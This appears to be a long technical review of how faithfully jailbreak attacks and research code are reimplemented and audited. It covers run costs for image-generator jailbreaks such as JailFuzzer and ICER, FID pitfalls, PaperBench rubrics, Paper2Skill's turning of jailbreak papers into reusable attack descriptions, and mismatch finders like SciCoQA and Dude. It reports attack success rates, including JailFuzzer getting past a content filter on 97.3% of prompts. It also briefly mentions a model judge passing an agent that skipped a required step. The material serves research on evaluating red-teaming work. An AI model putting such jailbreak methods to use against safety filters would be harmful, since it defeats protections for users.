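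### What a full check costs

The running time of a paper-matched run is roughly

time = requests × attempts × queries per attempt × (generation time + judging time)

If each query produces several pictures, the generation and judging times cover all of them.

Chin and colleagues measured 6 to 8 minutes per request for ICER on one Nvidia A6000 graphics card. ICER makes at most 30 queries per request, so each query took at least 12 to 16 seconds, including the time to rewrite the prompt, generate the pictures and judge them. The table uses 14 seconds for all the image attacks and one attempt per request. For a text attack of the same size, it uses the five seconds assumed earlier for Jailbreak Foundry.

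| Run | Requests | Queries per request | Seconds per query | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text attack of the same size | 200 | 7.04 | 5 | 2.0 hours |
| JailFuzzer, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 200 | 7.04 | 14 | 5.5 hours |
| JailFuzzer, newer target | 200 | 15.17 | 14 | 11.8 hours |
| ICER, nudity requests | 466 | 30 | 14 | 54 hours |

The query count for the newer target comes from *OrchJail* (2026), which tested JailFuzzer on image agents that can call several tools. SneakyPrompt needed about as many queries on those agents (14.97).

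JailFuzzer probably needs more time and hardware than these estimates suggest. Its two helper models need at least two A6000 cards running at the same time, so a 5.5-hour run uses at least 11 hours of card time. Image queries are also harder to run in parallel, because a local generator's images must share the same card, while a reviewer can send many text queries to a hosted model at once.

Repeated runs add the most time. Chin and colleagues ran ICER three times on each of six defended models. At 7 minutes per request, repeating just the nudity results would take about 980 hours, or 41 days on one GPU. To save time, they used 25 noise-removal steps instead of the standard 50, after finding that the safety results were similar. A reviewer who used 50 steps would double the generation time and depart from their settings.

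Attacks that rely on commercial models also cost money. Chin and colleagues paid $140 in fees for a single pass through the requests with APGP, a rival attack. That is more than Inspect Evals' $100 cap for a random subset.

With the same prompt, seed and settings, the original and rewritten software should produce nearly identical pictures. Comparing their output on a dozen harmless prompts before a full run would take a few minutes and could reveal a wrong sampler, negative prompt or number of steps.

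### What the 778 seconds include

*CIPHER* reports that building and auditing the code for each attack took an average of 778 seconds (13 minutes) and 2.56 audit rounds. The paper labels the 778 seconds as synthesis time and gives it for nine attacks. The earlier version gave the same averages for all eleven, but eleven whole numbers can't average 2.56, while nine can (23 rounds divided by 9 is 2.56).

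The 778 seconds can't include a full evaluation of the slower attacks. JailFuzzer needs about 1,408 queries for its 200 requests, which would leave just over half a second per query even if building the code took no time.

The earlier version also gives a total of about 48 hours on A100 graphics cards. It lists framework testing, the audit rounds and the standard benchmark as part of that total, but does not list the paper-matched runs. At the speeds Chin and colleagues report, SneakyPrompt alone would take 27 to 40 hours for 200 requests on an A6000. An A100 is faster, but 48 hours still seems too short for full paper-matched runs of all 11 attacks and the other work. Either those runs were smaller than the originals or the total leaves them out.

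According to the earlier version, people manually verified all the generated evaluation code, and a model analysed it too. The 778 seconds don't include the manual work, which may be a large part of the total effort.

### A silent error in an image metric

Some attack papers also report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of pictures differ. An image classifier called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those numbers for one set, and μ′ and Σ′ are the same for the other set, then

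FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower scores mean that the sets are more alike, and identical sets score 0.

Inception takes pictures 299 pixels wide, so the code has to shrink larger ones. The more a program shrinks a picture, the wider the area it should average over to get a clean result. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found that two widely used FID programs, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow, always averaged over the same small area. The shrunken pictures had jagged edges and noisy-looking hair, but the programs ran normally and printed believable scores.

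To measure the effect, they shrank one set of real photos from 1,024 pixels with a correct function and with the faulty ones. The photos were the same, so the FID should have been close to 0, but it was about 4.3. They also tested the face generator StyleGAN2, which scored 2.98 with correct resizing throughout and 7.45 when only the real photos were resized correctly. Recent generators usually differed by less than 1 point on these photos, so the error was larger than the differences researchers were trying to measure.

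When both sets of pictures went through the faulty function, StyleGAN2 scored 2.75, slightly better than the correct 2.98. A researcher would have no reason to suspect a fault from that score. A static audit could easily miss the fault too, because the code resizes pictures to 299 pixels, as a paper would describe. TensorFlow's function had an option to smooth the picture properly, but it was off by default.

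File formats caused a similar problem. Saving the real photos as JPEGs at a common default quality gave an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, although people could barely see a difference. But when the training photos were JPEGs, compressing a generator's pictures improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48.

Parmar and colleagues released a library, clean-fid, that resizes pictures consistently and recommended saving them in a lossless format. Their comparison is also a good test for a reimplementation. The same photos go through the old and new code, and a distance that isn't close to 0 is a reason to investigate.

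FID is slow to measure as well as fragile. Parmar and colleagues used 50,000 generated pictures, which would take 14 hours to generate at one per second. Smaller samples take less time but give biased scores, so a reviewer has to use the same number of pictures as the source paper. JailFuzzer's tests compared its pictures with sets of 1,000 generated and 4,000 real ones.

Some recent papers document these choices well. *Adaptive Fused Prior Transfer for Controllable Generative Image Compression* (2026) names the FID library and its exact version, and leaves out FID for a test set of 24 images. *HYDRO* (2026), which covers software for disguising faces, gives the crop and resized picture sizes. Both papers enlarge small pictures to 299 pixels, so the shrinking fault doesn't affect them. It could still affect attacks on Stable Diffusion, because that model's pictures are usually at least 512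 pixels wide.

Even a correctly calculated FID can be a very poor measure of what pictures look like. In *What FID Hides* (2026), the researchers started with 512 pictures of random noise and adjusted them only to match the mean and covariance of real photos. The pictures still looked like noise, but they scored a better FID than a second set of real photos did.

### Who looks at the pictures

Someone therefore has to look at some of the output, which may be sexual or violent. Inspect Evals suggests collecting 50 to 100 human ratings to check a judge, which could mean asking people to look at dozens of disturbing pictures.

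Researchers have mostly avoided showing people harmful pictures. Chin and colleagues asked 98 people to rate how similar pairs of pictures were, but used only harmless ones. The ratings support the similarity threshold of 0.7, but they don't test the software that decides whether a picture is harmful. Its nudity classifier gave many false alarms at the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.8. *Reason2Attack* uses a model as judge, asks it about each picture in several ways and takes a vote. Voting can reduce random mistakes, but it won't correct a model that consistently misreads a type of picture.

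A harmless substitute can cover much of the rest. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* includes a test that uses a filter blocking pictures of dogs and cats, and 100 prompts that ask for them. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, JailFuzzer got past this filter on 97.3% of prompts, using about 10 queries per prompt. A reviewer can run the same test and read every log and picture without seeing anything harmful. The attack's instructions need a small change to mention dogs and cats. The test exercises the search loop, query limit, seed handling and connection to the filter, but it can't check the harm judge.

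## PaperBench and Paper2Skill: scoring code against a list of required parts

In Jailbreak Foundry and CIPHER, the coder and the auditor work from the same plan, so a mistake in the plan misleads both. A reviewer can reduce this risk by writing a separate list of required parts before seeing the new work, then scoring the work one item at a time. PaperBench does this for whole programs, and Paper2Skill does it for written descriptions of attacks.

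### How PaperBench splits a paper into items

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on rebuilding the experiments in 20 machine learning papers from scratch, all featured at ICML 2024, a leading conference. Each agent received the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It was not allowed to use the reference repository, and it never saw the rubric, the list of requirements for grading its work.

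A rubric is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. This requirement splits into smaller and smaller ones until an expert could check each in less than 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails each of these smallest items, and the score of each branch is the weighted average of the items below it. The weights reflect how important an item is, not how hard it is to implement.

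The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these items, in three kinds:

| Kind | Items | Question for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 3,674 | Does the source code correctly implement this part? |
| Execution | 4,076 | Did this step happen when the code ran? |
| Result | 566 | Do the outputs agree with this finding in the paper? |

The number of items per paper ranges from 69 to 1,963, but a longer list doesn't necessarily cover the method in more detail. Only 126 of the 1,963 items concern the code, and nearly all the others check whether particular runs took place.

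Grading the code items is a static audit. Starace and colleagues added execution and result items because they considered it infeasible to establish that code is correct without running it. In their tests, OpenAI's o1 model scored 43% on code items, 4.5% on execution items and zero on result items. People who had or were working towards machine learning PhDs also scored lower on execution and results than on code. Their best attempts on three of the papers scored 72% for code, 20% for execution and 9% for results.

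Before grading, PaperBench runs each submission on a fresh machine so the judge can tell new results from numbers that the agent typed in. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, an unfinished port with agent instructions copied from the original in December 2025, lacked this safeguard. It ran the code in the same environment where the agent had worked, so leftover software could make a script succeed there that would fail on a clean machine. The port's documentation lists this difference. The port also had a placeholder instead of the rubric-based judge.

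### What the rubrics cost to write

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and colleagues reviewed it several times. One of the source paper's authors then corrected it, often over several more rounds. Each rubric took many tens of hours over multiple weeks. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. They found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality, and the models of the time couldn't write reliable ones alone.

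The authors' help makes these lists better than a plan based only on the paper's text, because an author can supply a setting that the paper never mentions. But the authors' code isn't the standard. Starace and colleagues found that the original repositories were often incomplete or buggy, so they wouldn't expect that code to get full marks.

### How well the judge agreed with people

Grading one submission by hand also took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built a model judge. For each item, it reads the paper, the clarifications and the submitted files. If the files don't all fit, it ranks them by relevance and reads at most the top ten. It is told to treat anything missing as a failure, so it could fail correct code in a file it didn't read.

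PaperBench tested its judge by comparing the judge's verdicts with human grades for partial reproductions of five papers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. Here precision and recall measure pass or fail verdicts on individual items, not reports of mismatches.

| Judge | F1, all items | F1, code items | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | $0 |
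| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | $830 |

PaperBench chose o3-mini as its grader because it was nearly as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the price. It estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200 (12 hours at $100 an hour).

The judge's F1 score was 0.94 on result items but only 0.72 on code items, so it was weakest at deciding whether code matches the paper. Its overall accuracy was 83%, which would mean about 70 wrong verdicts per submission on an average rubric of 416 items. Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out, so the total can be close to a human's score even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

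Small items still help a great deal. In one experiment, Starace and colleagues merged the lower branches of a rubric into fewer, broader requirements. The judge gave one submission 25% when it scored all 361 items, 30% with 30 broader items, and 93% with a single overall requirement. The experiment covered only one submission, but it is a good reason to distrust a model's single verdict that a whole program is faithful.

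### Later results on judges

Agents have improved a lot since 2025. On the version of PaperBench that grades only code items, *ReproAgent* (2026) reports a score of 73.7 for its own system and 73.5 for a rival, DeepCode. A judge with the 2025 error rate couldn't reliably tell which of the two systems was better.

Judges have improved too, though the tests differ. In *SA-Bench*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) split 30 papers into 1,491 claims about what the code must do, and had GPT-5.5 score each claim on a five-level scale without running the code. When people checked 200 of the scores, they agreed with about 87%. Most disagreements were over whether the code implemented the core mechanism incompletely or not at all.

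The judge gave 7,034 claims a score of zero. In about 41% of these cases, it found code with the right keywords that did something else. A reviewer who only searches for a function's name would pass such code.

Model judges also misread the list itself. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of judges overlooking a stated requirement or adding one of their own. In one example, an agent was required to read a file before editing it but didn't. The judge passed the agent anyway, reasoning that it had just created the file and so already knew its contents.

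The rule for combining verdicts also affects how consistent the overall grades are. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had two models each grade the same 52 AI-written research papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 rated single items more consistently, giving the same rating all four times in 93–95% of cases, compared with 88–90% for GPT-6 Astra. But Claude gave the same overall grade each time to only 58% of the papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. A paper had to pass every item in a category to pass that category, so one changed verdict could change the grade. GPT-6 Astra's changes more often fell on papers that had already failed for other reasons.

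Jailbreak Foundry's auditor accepts only a score of 100%, so a single grading error can make a faithful program fail. If the program has 50 required parts and the auditor judges each correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it passes only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. Such errors would barely change a weighted average like PaperBench's, but that kind of average can also hide a single serious fault.

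### Paper2Skill scores a description

*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns jailbreak papers into reusable method descriptions called Skills rather than full programs. A language model reads the paper and records the attack's steps, conditions, stopping rules and permitted variations, with pointers to the supporting passages. Fixed rules convert this record into a Skill. Another model uses the Skill to write test messages for each request, and shared software sends them to the victim model.

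The software sends messages prepared in advance, so it can't carry out an attack that rewrites its next message based on the victim's reply, even if the Skill describes that step perfectly.

Building a skill takes about 33,000 tokens per paper, compared with 3.86 million in Jailbreak Foundry. Using the skills to write the test messages took far more, at over 30 million tokens for each attack with 520 requests, although most of those tokens were cached.

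To measure fidelity, Wu and colleagues compare two sets of facts. O is the set of facts about the method that the Skill states. G is a list of core facts from the paper, prepared independently of the Skill. Each stated fact *o* gets a label tₒ for how well the full paper supports it, and each core fact *g* gets a label m_g for how well the Skill retains it. The labels are 0 (not at all), ½ (partly) or 1 (fully). Then

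P = Σ tₒ / |O|

R = Σ m_g / |G|

Fidelity = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

P is claim precision, the share of the Skill's claims that are correct. R is core-fact recall, the share of the core facts that the Skill includes. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low.

Suppose a hypothetical paper has five core facts:

| Core fact in the paper | Skill | tₒ | m_g |
|---|---|---|---|
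| A helper model rewords the request | The same | 1 | 1 |
| The attack makes up to 10 attempts | Up to 5 attempts | 0 | 0 |
| It stops at the first success | The same | 1 | 1 |
| The helper's temperature is 1 | The wording should vary | ½ | ½ |
| Each attempt starts from the original request | Not mentioned | – | 0 |

The Skill contains four claims, so P = 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. There are five core facts, so R = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The fidelity score is 100 × 2 × 0.625 × 0.5 / 1.125 = 55.6.

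Paper2Skill weights every core fact equally, unlike PaperBench. If a paper has 20 core facts and the Skill gets only the attempt limit wrong, it scores 95, even though that error alone can change the attack success rate by more than 20 points.

OpenAI models did the labelling, with gpt-6-sol extracting the facts and gpt-5.6-sol scoring them. Wu and colleagues don't describe testing these labels against human ones, so the error rate is unknown.

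### A fidelity score of 87.94 beside gaps of up to 37.5 points

Thirty Skills built from ten papers had an average fidelity score of 87.94. Precision was 90 and recall was 86. Wu and colleagues found at least one severe error in 3 of the 30 Skills (10%).

They ran six of the attacks on the datasets and victim models listed here and compared the attack success rates with the published ones:

| Attack | Victim model | Requests | Published | Reproduced | Gap (points) |
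|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEA | GPT-4o | 520 | 90.4% | 79.8% | −10.6 |
| FITD | GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 82.0% | −6.0 |
| ICE | GPT-4 | 520 | 72.6% | 84.4% | +11.8 |
| GPP | GPT-4o | 520 | 71.2% | 71.2% | −0.1 |
| LSR | GPT-4o mini | 200 | 28.0% | 65.5% | +37.5 |
| SSR | GPT-4o | 100 | 87.0% | 53.0% | −34.0 |

The mean attack success rate was 72.65%, compared with 72.86% in the source papers. As in Jailbreak Foundry, the difference is small because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The mean absolute gap is 16.7 points, nearly three times the 5.9 points for Jailbreak Foundry's 30 attacks, and only GPP came within five points of its published rate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the large individual differences but describe overall effectiveness as close to that of the original methods.

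Chance can't explain the two largest gaps, because the standard error of the reproduced rate is about 3 points for LSR and 5 for SSR. About 10% of the planned tests produced no definite verdict. The researchers counted these as unsuccessful attacks, which lowers the combined attack success rate from 84.6% to 76.0%. This might account for some of SSR's shortfall, but it makes LSR's excess harder to explain.

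The fidelity score of 87.94 means that, according to the models that did the labelling, the Skills kept most of the core facts and made few unsupported claims. It doesn't measure whether the test messages followed the Skills. The model that writes those messages has to make its own choices, so a model that writes better could produce a stronger attack than the one in the paper from the same accurate description.

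The ten papers behind the score include all six of these attacks, but Wu and colleagues report only the average. A separate score for each paper would help locate the problem. If LSR's Skill scored 95, a reviewer should next check the test messages and the judge, whereas a score of 60 would make the description itself the first thing to check.

Wu and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of building Skills. The fidelity score fell to 69 without the structured record and to 77 without the pointers to the source. These comparisons are weak because the simpler versions used excerpts of at most 4,096 tokens, and the full version may have used more of the paper.

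### What the list leaves out

With an item-by-item score, a reviewer who disagrees with a verdict can point to the requirement and the relevant lines of code, change the mark and recalculate the total. But if the list's author forgot a requirement, the score includes no verdict on it for a reviewer to dispute.

Lee and colleagues measured how often this happens. They asked scientists what a good follow-up to their own research would need and turned the answers into rubrics. The scientists later read AI-written follow-ups and named 133 major weaknesses. The rubrics covered 125 of these (94%), and the model judge agreed with the scientist on 104 (78% of the 133). More of the misses came from the judge than from gaps in the rubrics.

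The scientists also made 73 criticisms of the papers' overall quality. The rubrics covered 55, and the judge agreed on 35, less than half of the 73. Judging a follow-up paper involves more opinion than judging a reimplementation, so a list of required code should miss less than this.

Experts also forget things when they write lists. *DoGBench* (2026) compared software maintainers' criteria for documentation with criteria written by models. The models' lists covered 91% of the maintainers' 242 criteria and added 137 others, 76 of which were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated. When experts saw the added criteria, they often agreed with them.

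This suggests having a model propose items and a person approve them, as Hu and colleagues did for SA-Bench. Their reviewers rejected about 17% of the proposed claims and added some that the models had missed. Some of the rejected claims described an earlier method that the paper only cited, and others listed a reported result as something the code had to contain.

Skipping the human review is risky. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people used rubrics to pick the better of two answers. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with model-written ones, when guessing would give 50%. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written lists on answers to health questions. When a model edited answers to satisfy every item on such a list, their scores on an expert's list rose slightly or not at all, but editing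 them to fail the items lowered the expert scores substantially. A model-written list may therefore be more useful for detecting bad work than for confirming that work is good.

Both methods can also miss unwanted additions. Jailbreak Foundry's version of SATA-MLM had stronger retries than the original and scored 20 points too high. A PaperBench rubric would deduct nothing for that unless one of its items limited the retries. Paper2Skill's precision score can catch an addition because it checks every claim in the Skill against the full paper, including claims about things that are not on the core-fact list. It can't catch an addition that appears only in the test messages.

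A list will also lack rules that exist only in the code, such as MACHIAVELLI's fallback rule, unless the list's author reads the reference repository as well as the paper. A reviewer can search the paper and code for mismatches without a list, as the models tested in SCICOQA do.

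## SciCoQA and Dude: how many mismatches language models find

SciCoQA is a dataset of 635 known mismatches between papers and their code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych built it to measure how many of them a language model can find when given the paper and the repository but no list of required parts. Their main measure is recall, the share of known mismatches that a model reports. Precision is the share of a model's reports that are right.

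### Where the mismatches came from

Of the 635 mismatches, 92 are real. Some came from GitHub, a website where researchers publish code and users report problems as "issues". Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories. A small language model picked out 232 that seemed to describe a mismatch with the paper, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. They also gathered 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce published papers. GPT-5 extracted 132 possible mismatches from these, and the researchers kept 65.

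Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then checked all 124 cases against the paper and code, and the researchers settled the cases where the two models disagreed. That left 42 mismatches from issues and 50 from reproduction reports, covering 72 papers. This step removes false reports, but it can also remove a real mismatch that both models failed to recognize even when given a description of it. Such mismatches would be very hard for a model to find unaided, so the measured recall is probably a little too high.

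Most of the repositories belong to the papers' authors, but a few are reimplementations by other people. Baumgärtner and Gurevych kept those because researchers may build on them.

The other 543 mismatches are planted. GPT-5 received the paper and code of 204 projects, half of them outside computer science, and made small changes to the code so that it contradicted the paper. A typical change touches one file, removes about three lines and adds about two. In one case, the paper squares the magnitude of a complex number and the altered code squares only the real part, so 3 + 4i gives 9 instead of 25.

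### Three types of mismatch

SciCoQA sorts mismatches into three types. The examples in the table are all real cases.

| Type | Meaning | Real | Planted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | The code does something other than what the paper describes | 51 | 424 | The paper averages the accuracy of several answers, but the code takes the best one |
| Paper omission | The code has an important component that the paper doesn't describe | 29 | 64 | The code adds a normalisation step to a neural network |
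| Code omission | The paper describes a step that the code lacks | 12 | 55 | The paper trains on original and altered images, but the code uses only the altered ones |

Baumgärtner and Gurevych illustrate the task with an undocumented sigmoid. The source paper describes a network that adjusts its internal values, called features, to suit a chosen set of weights. Two small networks turn the weights into a scale σ and a shift μ, and each feature f becomes

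f′ = σf + μ

The code does the same, except that it first passes σ and μ through a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which the paper doesn't mention. The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the small networks produce σ = 3 and μ = −1, and the feature is 2. The paper's formula gives 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. In the code, the sigmoid changes σ to 0.95 and μ to 0.27, so the result is about 2.2. The code can only scale a feature down, without reversing its sign, and shift it upwards. The program still trains and produces normal-looking output. Someone who rebuilds the method from the text would leave the sigmoid out and get a different network.

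The dataset labels this a paper omission because the paper doesn't mention a sigmoid. It could also count as a difference, since the paper's formula allows values that the code can't produce. Borderline labels like this make the recall figures for each type somewhat uncertain.

### Results for 22 models

Each model received the paper and the repository in one prompt and wrote a list of mismatches. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, decided whether any item on the list described the known mismatch. The table shows the eight models with the best overall results.

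| Model | Recall, real | Recall, planted | Recall, real, without the paper | Reports per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% | 23.9% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% | 25.0% | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.1% | 17.4% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% | 29.3% | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41.3% | 44.0% | 22.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 48.4% | 18.5% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.8% | 41.4% | 17.4% | 4.0 |
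| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 48.6% | 12.0% | 2.2 |

The other 14 were GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 12 open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia families. None found more than 24% of the real mismatches.

The best model found the mismatch in 43 of the 92 real cases (46.7%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 57%, so the order of the top models is uncertain. A model that reports more mismatches also has more chances to include the known one. This may be why GPT-5 Mini beat the larger GPT-5, and why GPT-5 Codex, which is specialised for programming, did so badly with only 2.2 reports per paper.

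GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted mismatches, but this figure is hard to interpret because GPT-5 planted them. Its recall was 29 points lower on real mismatches, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 10 points lower. The real set has a larger share of paper omissions, which are harder to find, but that difference explains only about 3 of GPT-5's 29 points if its recall for each type of mismatch is the same in both sets.

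Planted errors seem to be easier to find in other fields too. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve models review chip designs. On the same designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a real one is in code that was written to look right. The planted cases in SciCoQA are still useful for ranking models, because recall on them correlates closely with recall on the real cases (r = 0.94).

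### Why some mismatches are harder to find

GPT-5 found 70% of code omissions, 68% of differences and 52% of paper omissions, counting real and planted cases together. Baumgärtner and Gurevych say paper omissions are harder to find because the model has to start from the code, which is full of details no paper would mention, and decide which ones matter. For the other two types, the model can use the paper as a specification and look for each described step in the code.

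The prompt may have made this worse. Its instructions were not to report information missing from the paper, "like hyperparameters", or missing implementations. A cautious model could easily apply the first instruction to an undocumented component. The second nearly rules out reporting code omissions, although models found those more often than any other type.

Long inputs also lowered recall. The median pair of paper and repository is about 57,000 tokens long, and more than a quarter exceed 100,000. GPT-5 found 77.5% of the mismatches when all the relevant code was in the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but only 50.7% when the last relevant file came after 131,000 tokens. GPT-5 could read almost all of its inputs in full, so the drop comes mainly from the difficulty of reasoning over so much text. A reviewer checking one rewritten attack can avoid some of this difficulty by supplying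 only the attack's module and the shared code it calls.

Most models did worst on papers from 2025, which came out after most of their training data. For older papers, the training data may include the method, or even a public discussion of the mismatch. A model checking a paper published last month won't have that help.

When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the paper, average recall for the eight models in the table fell from 39.9% to 20.8% on real cases. The models could still find some mismatches because repositories often summarise the paper in a readme file and models may remember the paper from training. GPT-5 found 51.0% of the planted mismatches from the code alone. The instructions for planting called for changes that nobody could identify without the paper, but many of the changes apparently look odd even without it.

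### A fuller count on 20 papers

The list of 92 real mismatches is incomplete, so a model may correctly report a mismatch that isn't on it. To measure precision, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand 224 unlisted reports from three models on 20 papers in their own fields. They combined the confirmed reports with the known mismatches and left out minor ones, mostly configurable settings, which gave them a pool of 129 mismatches.

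| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

Precision was far higher than recall for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. GPT-OSS 20B found slightly more mismatches but raised many more false alarms, usually because it misread the code. For example, it failed to recognize that a variable in the code was the same quantity the paper called by another name. One of Gemini's three false alarms occurred because the PDF-to-text conversion had dropped a term from a formula. A reviewer can prevent that kind of error by checking the converted equations first.

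The pool has 6.5 mismatches per paper, compared with 1.3 in the original list, so people who filed issues or wrote reproduction reports evidently noticed only a small share of the mismatches. The recall figures are also upper limits, because the pool can't include a mismatch that nobody reported.

### How Dude searches in both directions

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among several agents to raise recall. One search runs from the paper to the code and another from the code to the paper.

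To search from the paper, an agent first breaks the text into small claims about the algorithm, model, loss, evaluation, data and training. If the paper cites an earlier one for its setup, the agent looks up that setup on the web. A second agent then searches the repository for each claim and labels it as matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found.

This produces false alarms when the code agent reads too much into a general statement in the paper. For example, the agent may take "normalises the inputs" to mean one particular formula and report a mismatch when the code uses another. Dude therefore adds a negotiation step. An agent with the paper looks for explanations that go beyond the text and rewrites the claim more precisely, then an agent with the code checks it again. Two rounds are usually enough.

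In the search that starts from the code, an agent lists notable details that the earlier search didn't cover. Its instructions give examples, such as activation functions, extra loss terms and fallback rules. Another agent removes details that have little to do with the paper's contribution and looks for the rest in the text. Liu and colleagues give the example of code that stores numbers with less precision to save memory. A paper about compressing models should describe this, but a paper about a new network design may not need to.

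A claim in the paper with no matching code counts as a code omission, and a detail in the code with no matching text counts as a paper omission.

### Dude's recall, precision and token use

Liu and colleagues tested Dude and several simpler methods on the 92 real mismatches. The table gives their results with GPT-5.4, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Mismatches found | Recall | False alarms | Precision | Tokens (millions) |
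|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 58.7% | 5 | 91.5% | 0.71 |
| One agent, told to search both ways | 59 | 64.1% | 11 | 84.3% | 0.75 |
| Agents that debate | 55 | 59.8% | 4 | 93.2% | 1.28 |
| Plain multi-agent version | 69 | 75.0% | 24 | 74.2% | 1.04 |
| Dude without negotiation | 69 | 75.0% | 10 | 87.3% | – |
| Dude without filters | 75 | 81.5% | 26 | 74.3% | – |
| Dude | 74 | 80.4% | 5 | 93.7% | 0.76 |

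The plain multi-agent version searches in both directions but has no negotiation or filters. It found 15 more mismatches than a single agent but raised 19 more false alarms. Adding the filters to Dude removed 21 false alarms and only one real mismatch. Adding negotiation increased the number of mismatches found by five and halved the false alarms. Telling a single agent to search in both directions helped much less than giving the two searches to separate agents.

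Across four models (GPT, Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek), Dude's recall was higher than a single agent's for every type of mismatch. The average gain was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 points, as expected, since Dude adds a search that starts from the code.

With GPT-5.4, Dude used 0.76 million tokens, only 7% more than a single agent, because its agents exchange short structured files and keep a record of what they have already searched. Jailbreak Foundry's auditor used a similar amount, 0.81 million tokens per attack. With GPT-5.5, Dude used 0.96 million tokens, 22% more than a single agent, and reached 82.6% recall and 96.2% precision. A single GPT-5.5 agent had 64.1% recall, so the newer model alone didn't match Dude's recall.

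Liu and colleagues also ran the methods with GPT-5.4 on 20 newer papers from two leading conferences. Dude made 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones. A single agent made 29 valid and 3 invalid reports, and the plain multi-agent version made 46 valid and 21 invalid. All the methods together found 55 valid mismatches, and Dude found 81.8% of them.

Dude appears to have missed the undocumented sigmoid. Liu and colleagues describe a mismatch it didn't report, in which the code limits a module's outputs to between 0 and 1 while the paper describes unbounded ones. They say Dude missed it, even though the agent's instructions list activation functions as something to look for, because the agent has to work out what range of numbers the code can produce. Dude's false alarms include demonstration notebooks that use simpler settings than the real experiments.

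### What the scores support

Only part of the rise from 46.7% to 80.4% is due to Dude's design. A single GPT-5.4 agent already reached 58.7%. It was newer than the models in the SciCoQA study, it could open and search files instead of reading everything in one prompt, and a different judge model graded its answers.

It also had access to the web, as did every method that Liu and colleagues tested. The real mismatches come from public GitHub issues and published reports, and the SciCoQA answers are online too. Liu and colleagues don't describe blocking any of these pages, so an agent that looked up a repository could have found the issue that describes the mismatch. The comparison between Dude and the other methods is more reliable than the absolute scores, because they all had the same tools. The problem is also less likely to affect the 20 newer papers, which had no published list of mismatches.

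Dude's precision on SciCoQA should also be read with caution. Liu and colleagues calculate it from only listed mismatches and false alarms, leaving out valid reports that aren't on the list. The plain multi-agent version had 24 false alarms on SciCoQA's 72 papers, or one for every three papers, but 21 on the 20 newer papers, or about one each. Either the newer papers are harder or the check for false alarms was less thorough on SciCoQA.

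In a separate test, the paper agents and the code agents ran on different models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the paper agents matter more, but the scores they label F1 for the two single-model versions are identical to the precision scores in their main table. If the other scores from this test are also precision, they can't show which agents help find more mismatches.

The scores also depend on the judge, the model that decides whether an answer matches a known mismatch. Baumgärtner and Gurevych labelled 1,039 answers by hand, of which 143 matched. Against these labels, GPT-OSS 20B had an F1 score of 87.5%. If its errors were evenly split, it rejected about 18 correct answers and accepted about 18 wrong ones, and these errors would cancel out in a model's recall. Qwen3 32B scored 70.0% as a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge in the Dude study, agreed with people on 47 of 50 cases.

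Measured recall can depend on how the answers are scored. On the pool of 129 mismatches, GPT-5's recall was 51.2% in the hand-checked comparison and 63.6% when Baumgärtner and Gurevych later scored all 22 models. They don't explain the change, but scoring that many models probably required the automatic judge.

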